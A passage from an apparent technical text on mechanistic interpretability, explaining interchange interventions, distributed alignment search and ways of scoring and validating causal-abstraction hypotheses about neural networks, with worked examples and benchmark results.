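Geiger and colleagues show the difference with a two-unit network that computes "p and q". Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. The hypothesis is that the network stores p and q separately and then checks that both are true. The network's weights rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees:

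h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20° = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20° = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and the network answers "true" if this is above zero.

| p, q | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

All four answers are right. Suppose we claim that unit 1 stores p, and test this with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the high-level model, p changes to true and q was already true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The output is −0.26, which means "false", so the claim fails. It fails because p also adds 0.34 to unit 2, and we didn't copy that contribution from the source.

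Unit 1 fails on only this one of the 16 pairs of base and source, so a small sample could easily miss it. The claim that unit 1 stores q fails on five pairs.

But we can undo the rotation before making the replacement:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing y₁ gives (1, 1). Rotating this back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, so the output is 0.08 and the answer is "true". Both y₁ and y₂ pass on all 16 pairs. The hypothesis was true, and it failed earlier only because we had assumed that each variable had its own unit.

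Allowing only rotations, which preserve all distances and angles, helps prevent a false hypothesis from passing because of the choice of coordinates. For example, network B adds y and z first, but reversing the matrix Q, which turned network A's activations into network B's, would make x + y appear in network B. Q is not a rotation, and no rotation of network B's three units produces a part that passes every test for x + y. However, a direction found using rotations can still change the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

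### Distributed alignment search

In the "and" network, we could read the angle from the weights. In a trained network with hundreds of units per layer, we have to search for it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns the rotation from examples. The network and the high-level model both stay frozen, and only the rotation changes:

1. Choose a layer and the number of directions, k, that the variable may occupy. Start with a random rotation, and let R be its first k rows.
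2. Pick a base and a source. Make the replacement in the high-level model and record its output, which is the counterfactual label.
3. Run the network on both inputs and record the layer's activations, h_base and h_source.
4. Replace the base's values along the k directions with the source's: h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base).
5. Let the rest of the network run on h_new, and calculate the loss, which is −log of the probability that the network gives to the counterfactual label.
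6. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and repeat with other pairs.

In step 4, multiplying by R gives the values along the chosen directions, and multiplying by Rᵀ turns the difference back into ordinary activations. The k directions span a subspace. In the "and" network, R for p is the single row (0.94, 0.34).

After training, researchers measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of replacements after which the network gives the predicted output. They can't train on this score directly because a small rotation usually leaves every answer the same, which gives no clue about which way to turn. The loss does give a clue. In our failed test, replacing the value along unit 1 gave an output of −0.26. If we turn the direction by 10 degrees, the output rises to −0.06, which still means "false" but is closer to "true". At 20 degrees it reaches 0.08. (A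 turn of 15 degrees also passes on all 16 pairs, so a perfect score only roughly determines the direction.)

DAS can look for two variables at once by giving each its own directions. It sometimes replaces both variables, using a different source input for each. The rotation matrix for a 512-unit layer contains 262,144 numbers, but a variable with two directions needs only two rows of it, or 1,024 numbers. Researchers still have to choose the layer and the number of directions, k, though a later version called Boundless DAS learns k.

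### Comparing two pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on the same task as their hand-built network of shapes, which is to check whether two pairs of objects (w, x and y, z) are both matching or both mismatched. This time they trained a three-layer network, which represented each object as a list of random numbers and answered correctly even for objects it had never seen.

They tried three hypotheses about its intermediate variables. Half of the predicted answers were "true", so guessing would score about 0.5. The best scores in the first hidden layer were:

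| Hypothesised variables | DAS | Brute-force search | Closest neuron-aligned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether w = x | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object w is | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The last column comes from matching each direction in the rotation that DAS learned to the unit that contributed most to it. This scored higher than brute force on the first hypothesis, which was possible only because the brute-force search tried groups of neighbouring units, 32 in all, rather than every neuron-aligned map. Some other group of units might therefore score higher than 0.73.

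DAS scored higher with more directions: in a layer of 16 units, it scored 0.88 with one direction for each comparison, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. Its best score was 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, perhaps because the network had already combined the two comparisons by then.

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the examples used to train the rotation. Memorisation is unlikely to explain them, since a rotation of 16 units contains only 256 numbers and was trained on 640,000 examples. But DAS trains on labels from the hypothesis, so we also need to check whether it could make a false hypothesis pass.

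As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which got the task right only half the time. DAS could not raise the score above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". This seems right for the layers of 16 and 32 units they had studied. In very wide layers, however, a search through enough random directions can find some that control the answer, so a high score is more convincing if the same search fails on a random network of the same size.

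### A stored pair or a computed result

A perfect score also doesn't show whether the network has already computed the variable or only stored the values it needs to compute it. Network D, another adder, stores x, y and z in its three hidden units and adds them only at the output. We can test units 1 and 2 together for x + y, with 1, 2, 3 as the base and 6, 3, 0 as the source. The two units become 6 and 3, and the output is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12, just as in network A. Units 1 and 2 together pass on all million pairs of inputs.

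Network D implements the algorithm under the formal definition, because the alignment map can translate the activations 6 and 3 into the value 9. But no unit in its hidden layer contains the sum. The test shows that the two units with those activations affect the output only through x + y, but not that the network has added x and y by that layer.

To find out, we can check whether the site divides into parts that store the separate inputs. Replacing only unit 1 of network D gives 6 + 2 + 3 = 11, which is what we'd expect if that unit stores x. Unit 1 of network A stores only the sum, so we can't replace part of it to change x alone.

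Geiger and colleagues do the same with learned directions. They freeze the rotation that DAS found for a variable, then train a second rotation inside the variable's subspace to try to make half of its directions store one of the inputs. The counterfactual labels for this training come from a high-level model in which that input is the variable.

Suppose the first pair in the base is two different objects, A and B, and the first pair in the source is B and C. If we take only the first object from the source, the pair becomes B and B, which match. A network that still stores the objects can then give the answer for a matching pair. But if it has kept only the fact that the objects differ, which is true of both the base and the source, combining parts of the two shouldn't reliably produce that answer.

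In the equality network, the second search scored 0.50 to 0.51, no better than guessing. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network stores the result of the comparison and that it "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". The evidence supports their conclusion, but it comes from a failed search, and the network could store the objects in a form that no rotation can separate.

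They got a different result with BERT on the negation task from their 2020 study. The algorithm for that task stores the relation between two words and reverses it if there is a "not". They trained BERT until it made no mistakes, then applied DAS to the activations at the special position used to produce BERT's answer.

In layer 9 of 12, DAS found 256 directions for the relation between the words and another 256 for whether there was a negation. Together these scored 1.00, compared with 0.51 for the closest neuron-aligned map. (The paper's brute-force scores for BERT are identical to those for the equality network, which is probably a copying mistake.)

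A search for one of the words inside the directions for the relation scored 0.97 to 0.98. The apparent stored relation was therefore what the paper calls a "data structure" of two word identities. These directions supply everything BERT uses to judge the relation, but that doesn't show that BERT had worked out the relation by layer 9, since its remaining layers could still compare the words.

### Choosing from ready-made features

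DAS learns new directions for each hypothesis, while desiderata-based masking (DBM) starts with a fixed list of candidate units and learns which to replace. Each unit has a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its activation comes from the source input. Training adjusts these numbers using counterfactual labels, and rounding them to 0 or 1 then selects the units to replace.

Besides units, the candidates can be principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Both come from the activations alone, without any hypothesis about the algorithm. If they worked as well as DAS, this would suggest we could break down a network's activations once and then find many variables in the result.

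Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on a shared set of tasks, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Three of the variables show what the tasks involve:

- **Answer position.** A multiple-choice question lists brown second among four colours labelled X, C, P and A, and brown is correct. In the source question, the correct answer is fourth and has the label D. Replacing only the position should make the network answer A. If the answer letter comes along too, it will say D.
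- **Carry.** The sum 17 + 25 carries a one from the units column, and 30 + 47 doesn't. Taking the carry from the second sum should change the first answer from 42 to 32.
- **Country.** Each prompt asks about a city's country, continent or language. Replacing the country should change the answer to a question about the country and leave the other answers alone. These prompts come from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark.

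For each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few positions in the prompt and kept the best one. They reported the average over all layers and the score for the best layer. They didn't include a random subspace for comparison, but Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measured one with the same number of directions as DAS. The table gives the average IIA in per cent, with the best layer in brackets:

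| What the intervention replaces | Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B | Country, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (93) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Units chosen by a mask | 63 (84) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components chosen by a mask | 52 (81) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Autoencoder features chosen by a mask | 51 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| The whole activation | 44 (77) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |
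| A random subspace | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 51 (51) |

DAS did best on most of the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because only DAS could tailor its directions to the variable. Autoencoder features were generally no better than individual units, which is more informative. Researchers train these autoencoders to separate a network's concepts, so we might have expected a mask to find the variables more easily among their features.

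The random subspace provides a baseline for the last column. The answer shouldn't change on half of the country tests, so an intervention that does almost nothing gets about half of the tests right. Replacing the whole activation did worse than that because it also changed the continent and language. DAS averaged only 7 points more than a random subspace, and autoencoder features averaged 1 point less.

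The carry was also hard to find. In Gemma-2, DAS averaged 31%, compared with 26% for a random subspace. Mueller and colleagues describe all the Gemma-2 results as at chance. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no set of directions captures.

Other methods have scored higher. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that two extensions of DAS with non-linear steps raised the average for country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. But they warn that such methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the network.

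Features learned without a hypothesis have improved too. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe a layer's activations as a collection of regions, each with a centre and a few directions in which activations vary around it. A mask chooses among the centres and directions. For a city's continent in Gemma-2, this method scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for autoencoder features and 84.2% for DAS. For the answer position, it scored 80.2%, well below the 92.0% for DAS. The researchers took the other methods' scores from the benchmark and measured their own on its validation questions, so small differences may not be meaningful.

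When Shafran and colleagues let the mask use only the centres, the score for continent stayed at 86%, but the score for answer position fell from 80% to 39%. Activations for cities on different continents seem to fall in different regions, while the answer position seems to depend on where an activation lies within its region. A method that finds one kind of variable may therefore miss another.

### Searching across positions

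A language model has a separate set of activations for each token in the prompt, so researchers also have to choose where in the text to intervene. They often pick the last token of a name, such as "nna" in "Vienna". *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice with a second neural network, which takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's activations on the base and the source, then selects which tokens to pair up and which directions to replace.

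On the full RAVEL benchmark, which also covers Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs, HyperDAS scored 84.7 out of 100 for Llama3-8B, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS that always used the last token of the name. The score averages how often an intervention changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computing power in a comparison on one attribute.

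A search this flexible can find ways to score well without finding the variable. If HyperDAS had access to the attribute the base prompt asked about, it could intervene only when that attribute matched the description. Sun and colleagues therefore hide that part of the prompt from it. They also penalise it for copying one source token into several base tokens, and at test time they allow only one-to-one pairs. Without the penalty, HyperDAS learned to spread the information over most of the prompt, a strategy that stopped working under the one-to-one rule.

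Even with these precautions, HyperDAS often read an attribute from the last token of a name and inserted it at the second-to-last token. This is odd for a method meant to find where the network stores the attribute, since we'd expect to read it and change it in the same place. Sun and colleagues trained a symmetric version that treated the base and source alike. It scored 76.9, and most of the drop came from verbs. On cities it did slightly better than the original, and both did far better than the simpler version of DAS. So at least for cities, the improvement doesn't depend on reading from one place and writing to another.

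### Using the network's own answers as labels

All of these supervised methods need counterfactual labels, which usually come from running the high-level model. Nobody can write that model for many tasks, such as answering school science questions, which requires knowledge that no short algorithm contains. Muratore and Mathis therefore ask the researcher only for a list of possible answers and a rule for how the replacement should change them, and get the rest from the network.

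For the position of the correct option, the list is the four labels in order. If the network gives the fourth option a probability of 80% on the source question, training searches for directions that make it give the fourth option 80% on the base question too. This method needs no answer key, but it doesn't always save much work. For the carry, writing the list means working out each sum both with and without the carry.

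With the same amount of training, the method scored 90.2% for answer position in one layer of Gemma-2 and DAS scored 91.7%, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. On the questions about cities, DAS did better for all three attributes in both models tested. Muratore and Mathis attribute this to the network's own answers, which were often spread over many possibilities.

The network's answers are especially useful as labels when they are wrong. Gemma-2 got about 80% of the science questions right. Muratore and Mathis took 111 pairs in which it had answered the source question incorrectly and checked whether the replacement carried over its actual choice. Directions trained on the network's own answers did this 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the correct answers. This makes sense because we can't infer what the network stored from the correct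 answer to a question it got wrong.

They also tested whether the directions for answer position stored a position independently of the labels used in training. They trained the directions on questions with capital letters as labels, then changed the labels without retraining. The replacement worked every time when both questions used lowercase letters, and on 92% to 96% of pairs when only the source used digits. When only the base used digits, it worked on only 45% to 49%, even though the model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The directions therefore seem to store the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but the model must also use something else when it has to answer with a digit.

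## Scoring a hypothesis that holds only partly

The formal definition of abstraction allows no exceptions, so one wrong output is enough to refute a hypothesis. Trained networks rarely meet that standard. Researchers therefore usually report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In symbols, this is:

IIA = Pr[N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

Here b and s are a base and a source drawn from some set of inputs. N(b, s) is the network's output on the base after replacing the tested part's activations with those from the source, and H(b, s) is the high-level model's output after the matching replacement. If the base and source are always the same input, the replacement changes nothing, and IIA measures only how often the network and the high-level model give the same answer.

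IIA is one measure of approximate abstraction. Any such measure needs a way to compare two results, a distribution of interventions, and a way to combine the comparisons into one number. IIA checks only whether the outputs match and averages the results. *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, the follow-up to Beckers and Halpern's paper, uses the largest error instead. If an adder is off by 1 after one replacement in a million, its IIA is 0.999999, but its largest error is the same as if it were off by 1 every time.

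### The score of a part that does nothing

Suppose a network answers every question correctly, and the high-level model predicts that a replacement will change the answer for 30% of pairs. We test a part that has no effect on the output, such as unit 3 of network A. Replacing its value never changes the answer, which is what the high-level model predicts for the other 70% of pairs, so this useless part has an IIA of 0.70.

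We can calculate this baseline, the score of a part that does nothing, before running any tests. It is 1 minus the variable's influence in the high-level model. Influence, as Datta and colleagues define it, is the share of pairs whose answer should change when we draw the base and source independently. The baseline is 0.067 for x + y in the adder and 0.998 for the program that checks whether three digits add up to 27.

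The simplest remedy is to count only the pairs whose answer should change. Suppose the IIA is 0.85, the answer should change for 30% of pairs, and the network is right on all the other pairs. Then it is right on only half of the pairs whose answer should change, since 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85.

But counting only those pairs can favour a part that contains too much. If we replace network A's whole hidden layer, the output becomes the source's answer, which looks like a success whenever the base and source have the same z. We therefore also need pairs like base (1, 2, 3) and source (6, 3, 0), where the predicted answer of 12 is neither the base's answer nor the source's. We also need pairs like base (1, 2, 3) and source (2, 1, 8), where x + y is the same and the answer should stay at 6. Replacing the whole layer would change it to 11. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can balance the test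 set so that half of the answers should change, which gives a useless part a score of 0.5.

Even on a balanced test, a score needs a comparison. It can be compared with the scores of rival algorithms, since similar algorithms often make the same predictions, or with scores from networks that can't do the task. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested a BERT model they had trained for a task, one they hadn't, and an older type of network that had failed to learn it. The random networks used to check DAS serve the same purpose.

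### The largest set of inputs that passes

In that 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT compares phrases when it judges if one sentence follows from another. They took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried the replacement on all million ordered pairs. They then made a graph with each example as a point and drew a line between two points if the replacement worked in both directions. They used the size of the largest clique as the score, rather than an average. A clique is a group in which a line joins every two members, so the network gives the predicted output for every replacement within it.

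A part of the model that does nothing can also form a clique. In the adder, x + y is 9 for 100 of the 1,000 inputs, and swapping x + y among those inputs should never change the answer, so a part that does nothing passes every swap. Geiger and colleagues therefore required the clique to contain at least one pair for which the swap should change the answer. This rules out parts that do nothing, but it is a weak requirement because one pair is enough.

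The average and the largest clique can differ greatly. Suppose two networks are each tested on 1,000 inputs and each have an IIA of 0.85:

| Where the failures are | IIA | Largest passing set |
|---|---|---|
| In every pair that includes one of the same 80 inputs | 0.85 | 920 |
| Scattered at random over all pairs | 0.85 | About 28 |

In the first network, the hypothesis holds for 92% of inputs, so it holds for both inputs in about 85% of pairs (0.92²). In the second, a replacement works in both directions for 72% of pairs, but as a group of inputs grows, it becomes very unlikely that every pair in it will pass. The clique size is more useful for the first network, where it shows that we can rely on the hypothesis for a large set of inputs. It is too harsh for the second, where the hypothesis predicts 85% of interventions but the clique contains only 28 of 1,000 inputs.

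### Dividing the inputs

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the same kind of graph to find out what the passing inputs have in common. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Build the graph and look for a large group in which lines join at least 98% of pairs. Allowing a few failures stops them from breaking up an otherwise consistent group.
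4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and check what distinguishes the groups.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to work out whether (o₁ and o₂) or o₃ is true. Each of the three conditions was true half the time, and the network was right 99.7% of the time. Their first hypothesis had only one variable, the final answer. Using DAS, they found a place in layer 7 that seemed to store the answer, with an IIA of about 0.78.

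The graph split the inputs into two groups, depending on whether o₁ and o₂ were both true. Replacements usually worked within each group and failed between them. We would expect this if the location stored only o₃. The answer is the same as o₃ unless o₁ and o₂ are both true. In that case the answer is always "true", so no replacement within that group should change it.

We can check this explanation against the score. If the location stores only o₃, the hypothesis fails when o₃ is false in the source and exactly one of the two inputs has both o₁ and o₂ true. If the conditions are independent, this happens with probability 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. The predicted IIA is therefore 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. A part that did nothing would score 0.53.

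Li and colleagues then added "o₁ and o₂" to the hypothesis as a variable, found a place in the network that partly matched it, and divided the inputs again, which separated out o₁. They conclude that the network computes (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, rather than the equivalent (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃). The example shows well how to learn from a failed hypothesis, but someone still has to recognise what the inputs in each group have in common, which is much easier with three known conditions.

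They also tested Gemma-2-2B on prompts describing ten people and what they did, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs worked in both directions. The group that passed consisted mostly of questions about the first three people and the last, and the hypothesis usually failed for the six in between. IIA was 90% among new inputs that a classifier chose by position alone, and 98% among those it chose using sparse autoencoder features of the model's activations.

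The last test is less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for the directions that store a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B and got an IIA of only 14.3% on new examples. When they divided the inputs, one group was mostly English-speaking cities and another was mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But replacing English with English shouldn't change the answer, so directions that had no effect would also score high within these groups. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions separate a few major languages instead of representing language in general. The high scores within groups are weak evidence even for this narrower claim, and the failures between groups are more informative.

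### Error bounds that allow for checking as you go

These scores come from samples, and the usual error bounds assume that researchers choose the number of pairs in advance. If they watch the score and stop when it looks good, those bounds no longer apply.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that stay valid however often someone checks the results. The simple version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, assigning 0.05 × 6/(π²n²) to the point after n tests. After 5,000 tests, the margin of error is 0.046, compared with 0.019 if the number of tests had been fixed in advance.

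A tighter version uses betting. For each possible value of the true score, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so we can reject any value against which the gambler does. This works especially well when the network almost always agrees with the hypothesis, because the results then vary little.

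Asiaee tested both versions on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each high-level model was a smaller network that kept or combined some of the 512 units in one layer. Every test took a random selection of values from a second image, replacing each with probability p. These are the results for models with 256 units:

| High-level model | IIA, p = 0.5 | IIA, p = 0.1 | Tests to show IIA ≥ 0.90 at p = 0.1: simple bound | Betting |
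|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the units that vary most | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Combines units using learned formulas | 0.56 | 0.98 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keeps random units | 0.52 | 0.95 | 3,549 | 249 |

Betting greatly reduces the number of tests, but the difference between the two IIA columns matters more. The same high-level model can score 0.69 or 0.99 depending on how many values each test replaces, and even a random half of the units scores 0.95 when the replacements are mild. A score therefore means little unless researchers also report how they chose the interventions.

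Tighter bounds also help to compare rival hypotheses. Asiaee tested the model that combines units and the one that keeps random units on the same pairs, and estimated a difference of 0.033 between them at p = 0.5. The margin of error was 0.067 with the simple bound and 0.016 with betting, so only the betting margin was small enough to show that the model that combines units was better.

Researchers can also look for failures by testing more interventions like those that have already failed, then reweighting the results so that the average still applies to the original distribution. In one comparison, this method needed more tests than purely random sampling. It took a median of 118 tests to show that a hypothesis scored below 0.70, compared with 88 for random sampling. Showing that another hypothesis scored at least 0.90 took 3,800 tests, compared with 1,217.

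Asiaee acknowledges that these bounds account only for sampling error. They can show that a hypothesis would score at least 0.90 on a given test, but not that the test is a good one.

### Trying the measures on known systems

To find out whether a measure is any good, we can try it on systems whose structure we already know. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared more than thirty measures on ten systems, including a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, a microprocessor and a small transformer. For each system they wrote a correct high-level model and some incorrect ones. They also built six small examples with errors that are hard to detect from ordinary outputs:

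| Error in the hypothesis | Did IIA detect it? |
|---|---|
| It omits a variable that affects the result | No |
| It omits a backup route to the output | No |
| It gets an intermediate value wrong, but a later step compensates | No |
| It says the output depends on an intermediate value when it doesn't | Yes |
| It is wrong about intermediate values that ordinary inputs don't produce | Yes |
| It says the output doesn't depend on an intermediate value when it does | No |

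Their own measure, Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), detected all six. It sets variables to values across their whole range instead of copying values from a source, and it adds random noise to the parts the hypothesis leaves out. On most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell good hypotheses from bad ones.

IIA is probably better than its result of two out of six suggests. In the third example, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the hypothesis is that it computes m = 3x and then (2/3)m + 3. This hypothesis is correct if the alignment map multiplies the system's m by 1.5. The example counts as an error only because Méloux and colleagues fixed a different map in advance.

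The last result is also odd, because an ordinary interchange intervention should detect that error. The system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while under the hypothesis y = 3x + 2 regardless of m. Take x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source. Replacing the base's m with the source's changes the system's output from 2 to 5, but the hypothesis predicts 2. Their version of the test may not have intervened on m when m had no effect under the hypothesis.

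The first two failures are real limitations of interchange interventions, which don't disturb the parts that a hypothesis leaves out. CAE does disturb them, but it needs a complete translation between activations and high-level values, and interchange interventions are useful largely because they don't need one. Méloux and colleagues also note that only two of their main systems had any left-out parts, so the evidence for this feature of CAE comes mostly from small examples.

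The transformer in this experiment came from Tracr, a program that turns a short algorithm directly into a network's weights. It ranked the items in a list, and the incorrect hypothesis failed only when the first item was the smallest. In a list of ℓ items this happens with probability 1/ℓ, and detecting the error reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions. In general, the number of tests needed depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network. If a failure occurs in 1% of tests, we need about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

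### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Compiled networks have exactly the structure researchers gave them, but they are probably much tidier than trained ones. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and others introduced in 2022, gives a trained network a known algorithm. Researchers choose in advance which part of the network should store each variable. They then make matching replacements in the network and the high-level model, and adjust the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the high-level model's. In *CAuSE* (2025), the loss is the KL divergence, which measures how much the two sets of output probabilities differ.

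This kind of training is almost the reverse of DAS, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the alignment map. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher supplies the structure and the training imposes it. A high IIA after such training therefore isn't evidence of what networks learn by themselves. But we can then use the network to check a test, since a good test should accept the chosen algorithm and reject its rivals.

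*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for choosing between rival algorithms, using networks whose algorithms are known. The method starts with a list of possible algorithms, picks an intervention for which at least two of them predict different results, and removes those that predict the wrong result. It repeats this until no allowed intervention can separate the remaining algorithms. The test networks read images of three digits in which the colour of each digit depended on its size, so a network could get the right answer from either shape or colour.

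This took an average of 13.6 interventions per image, and the conclusions were correct whenever the true algorithm was on the list. But when Khanzadeh and colleagues tried networks that bypassed a unit on which every listed algorithm relied, the method could give a false guarantee without warning. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these false guarantees. So it makes sense to use targeted tests to choose between the listed algorithms, and then random tests to check whether all of them are wrong.

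### What a score of 0.85 can mean

Suppose the test set is balanced and a hypothesis scores 0.85. Before questioning the algorithm, we should check whether we have found the right part of the network. In the network that compared pairs of objects, for example, the same hypothesis scored higher when DAS could use more directions. If a wider search raises the score, but not on a random network, the problem was the location.

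The network may instead use the algorithm on most inputs and do something else on the rest. If so, the failures should keep involving the same inputs, and a classifier should be able to predict which new inputs will fail. Among the inputs that pass, the replacements should produce the answer the algorithm predicts even when that answer differs from the original one.

The part may instead follow a similar algorithm on every input. Dividing the inputs isn't enough to rule this out. In the logic task, the inputs formed two neat groups even though one rule, that the location stores o₃, explains the results in both. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to write down the rival algorithm and test it on the pairs that failed. If the location stores o₃, replacements between the two groups should have the same effect as changing o₃, and the new hypothesis should score close to 1.

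The network could also combine two methods on the same input, as some of the networks trained on modular addition did. Replacing the part that one method uses would then change the answer only when that method outweighs the other. The output probabilities can reveal this, because they should move towards the predicted answer even when the answer stays the same. A stronger test is to find the part that the second method uses and replace both parts together, taking their activations from the same source input. If the two methods together account for the answer, most of the remaining failures should disappear.

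## Interventions that put a network in states it never reaches

An interchange intervention combines activations from different real inputs, and there may be no single input that produces the combination. In network A, for example, unit 1 stores x + y, unit 2 stores z and unit 3 stores y. If we run it on 1, 2, 3 and take unit 1 from 9, 9, 0, the hidden activations become 18, 3, 2. No three digits produce these activations, because x + y can be 18 only if y is 9, and unit 3 still stores 2. The output is 21, as the high-level model predicts, but only because the output doesn't depend on unit 3.

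If a downstream component responded to the odd combination, the swap could produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. This is a serious objection to methods like DAS, which learn directions that give the predicted output, regardless of the pathway.

### A direction that works by accident

The simplest case has two activations and is a simplified version of an argument in Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The first activation, t, is either −1 or 1, and the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second is always 0, and the network outputs its value, so the output is 0 for every input.

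Swapping either activation alone doesn't change the output. But swapping along the diagonal direction, which gives both activations equal weight, replaces their sum and keeps their difference. Suppose the base input has t = −1 and activations (−1, 0), and the source input has t = 1 and activations (1, 0). After the swap, the activations must add up to 1 and keep the base's difference of −1, so they are (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. The opposite swap gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. The output now follows the source's t, as if the network had been using t.

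Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. The diagonal is associated with t because of the disconnected direction and affects the output because of the dormant one. The value 2a + b in an earlier example had the same split between association and influence, but intervening exposed the mistake in that case, whereas it causes the mistake here.

Their full example adds a third unit, so that the network does use its input. On input x, the hidden units are x, 0 and x, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, which is x. With −1 as the base and 1 as the source, we get:

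| What we replace | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1, 0, −1 | −1 |
| Unit 3 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal of units 1 and 2 | 0, 1, −1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 entirely | 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

The diagonal passes the test for every base and source, as unit 3 does. But replacing units 1 and 2 entirely has no effect, which would be strange if a direction inside them carried the input to the output.

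### A dormant route in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using text like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a block of units that processes each position in the text separately. This MLP seemed to contribute little to the task.

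They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They tested both on text with new names, places and wording. Each source was the same text with the first two names in the opposite order, so a successful swap should make GPT-2 prefer the repeated name. They mainly measured the percentage of the correct name's lead, in log-odds, that the swap removed. At 100%, the average lead is zero.

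| What the swap replaces | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: the learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: the learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

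The MLP has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its overlap with those dimensions. Replacing the whole MLP slightly increased the correct name's lead. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so here they removed whatever three of the heads that read the signal ignore.)

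Makelov and colleagues also ran an MLP with random weights alongside the real one, searched it for a direction, and added the effect of the swap to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the lead than the direction in the trained MLP did. The effect seems to come from the MLP's position rather than what it has learned. Any MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it will receive the signal, so some direction in the MLP will be associated with the signal. Another direction will be able to write the signal, because an MLP can usually write in any direction of the residual stream. A search can combine these two directions, so they expect such cases to be common.

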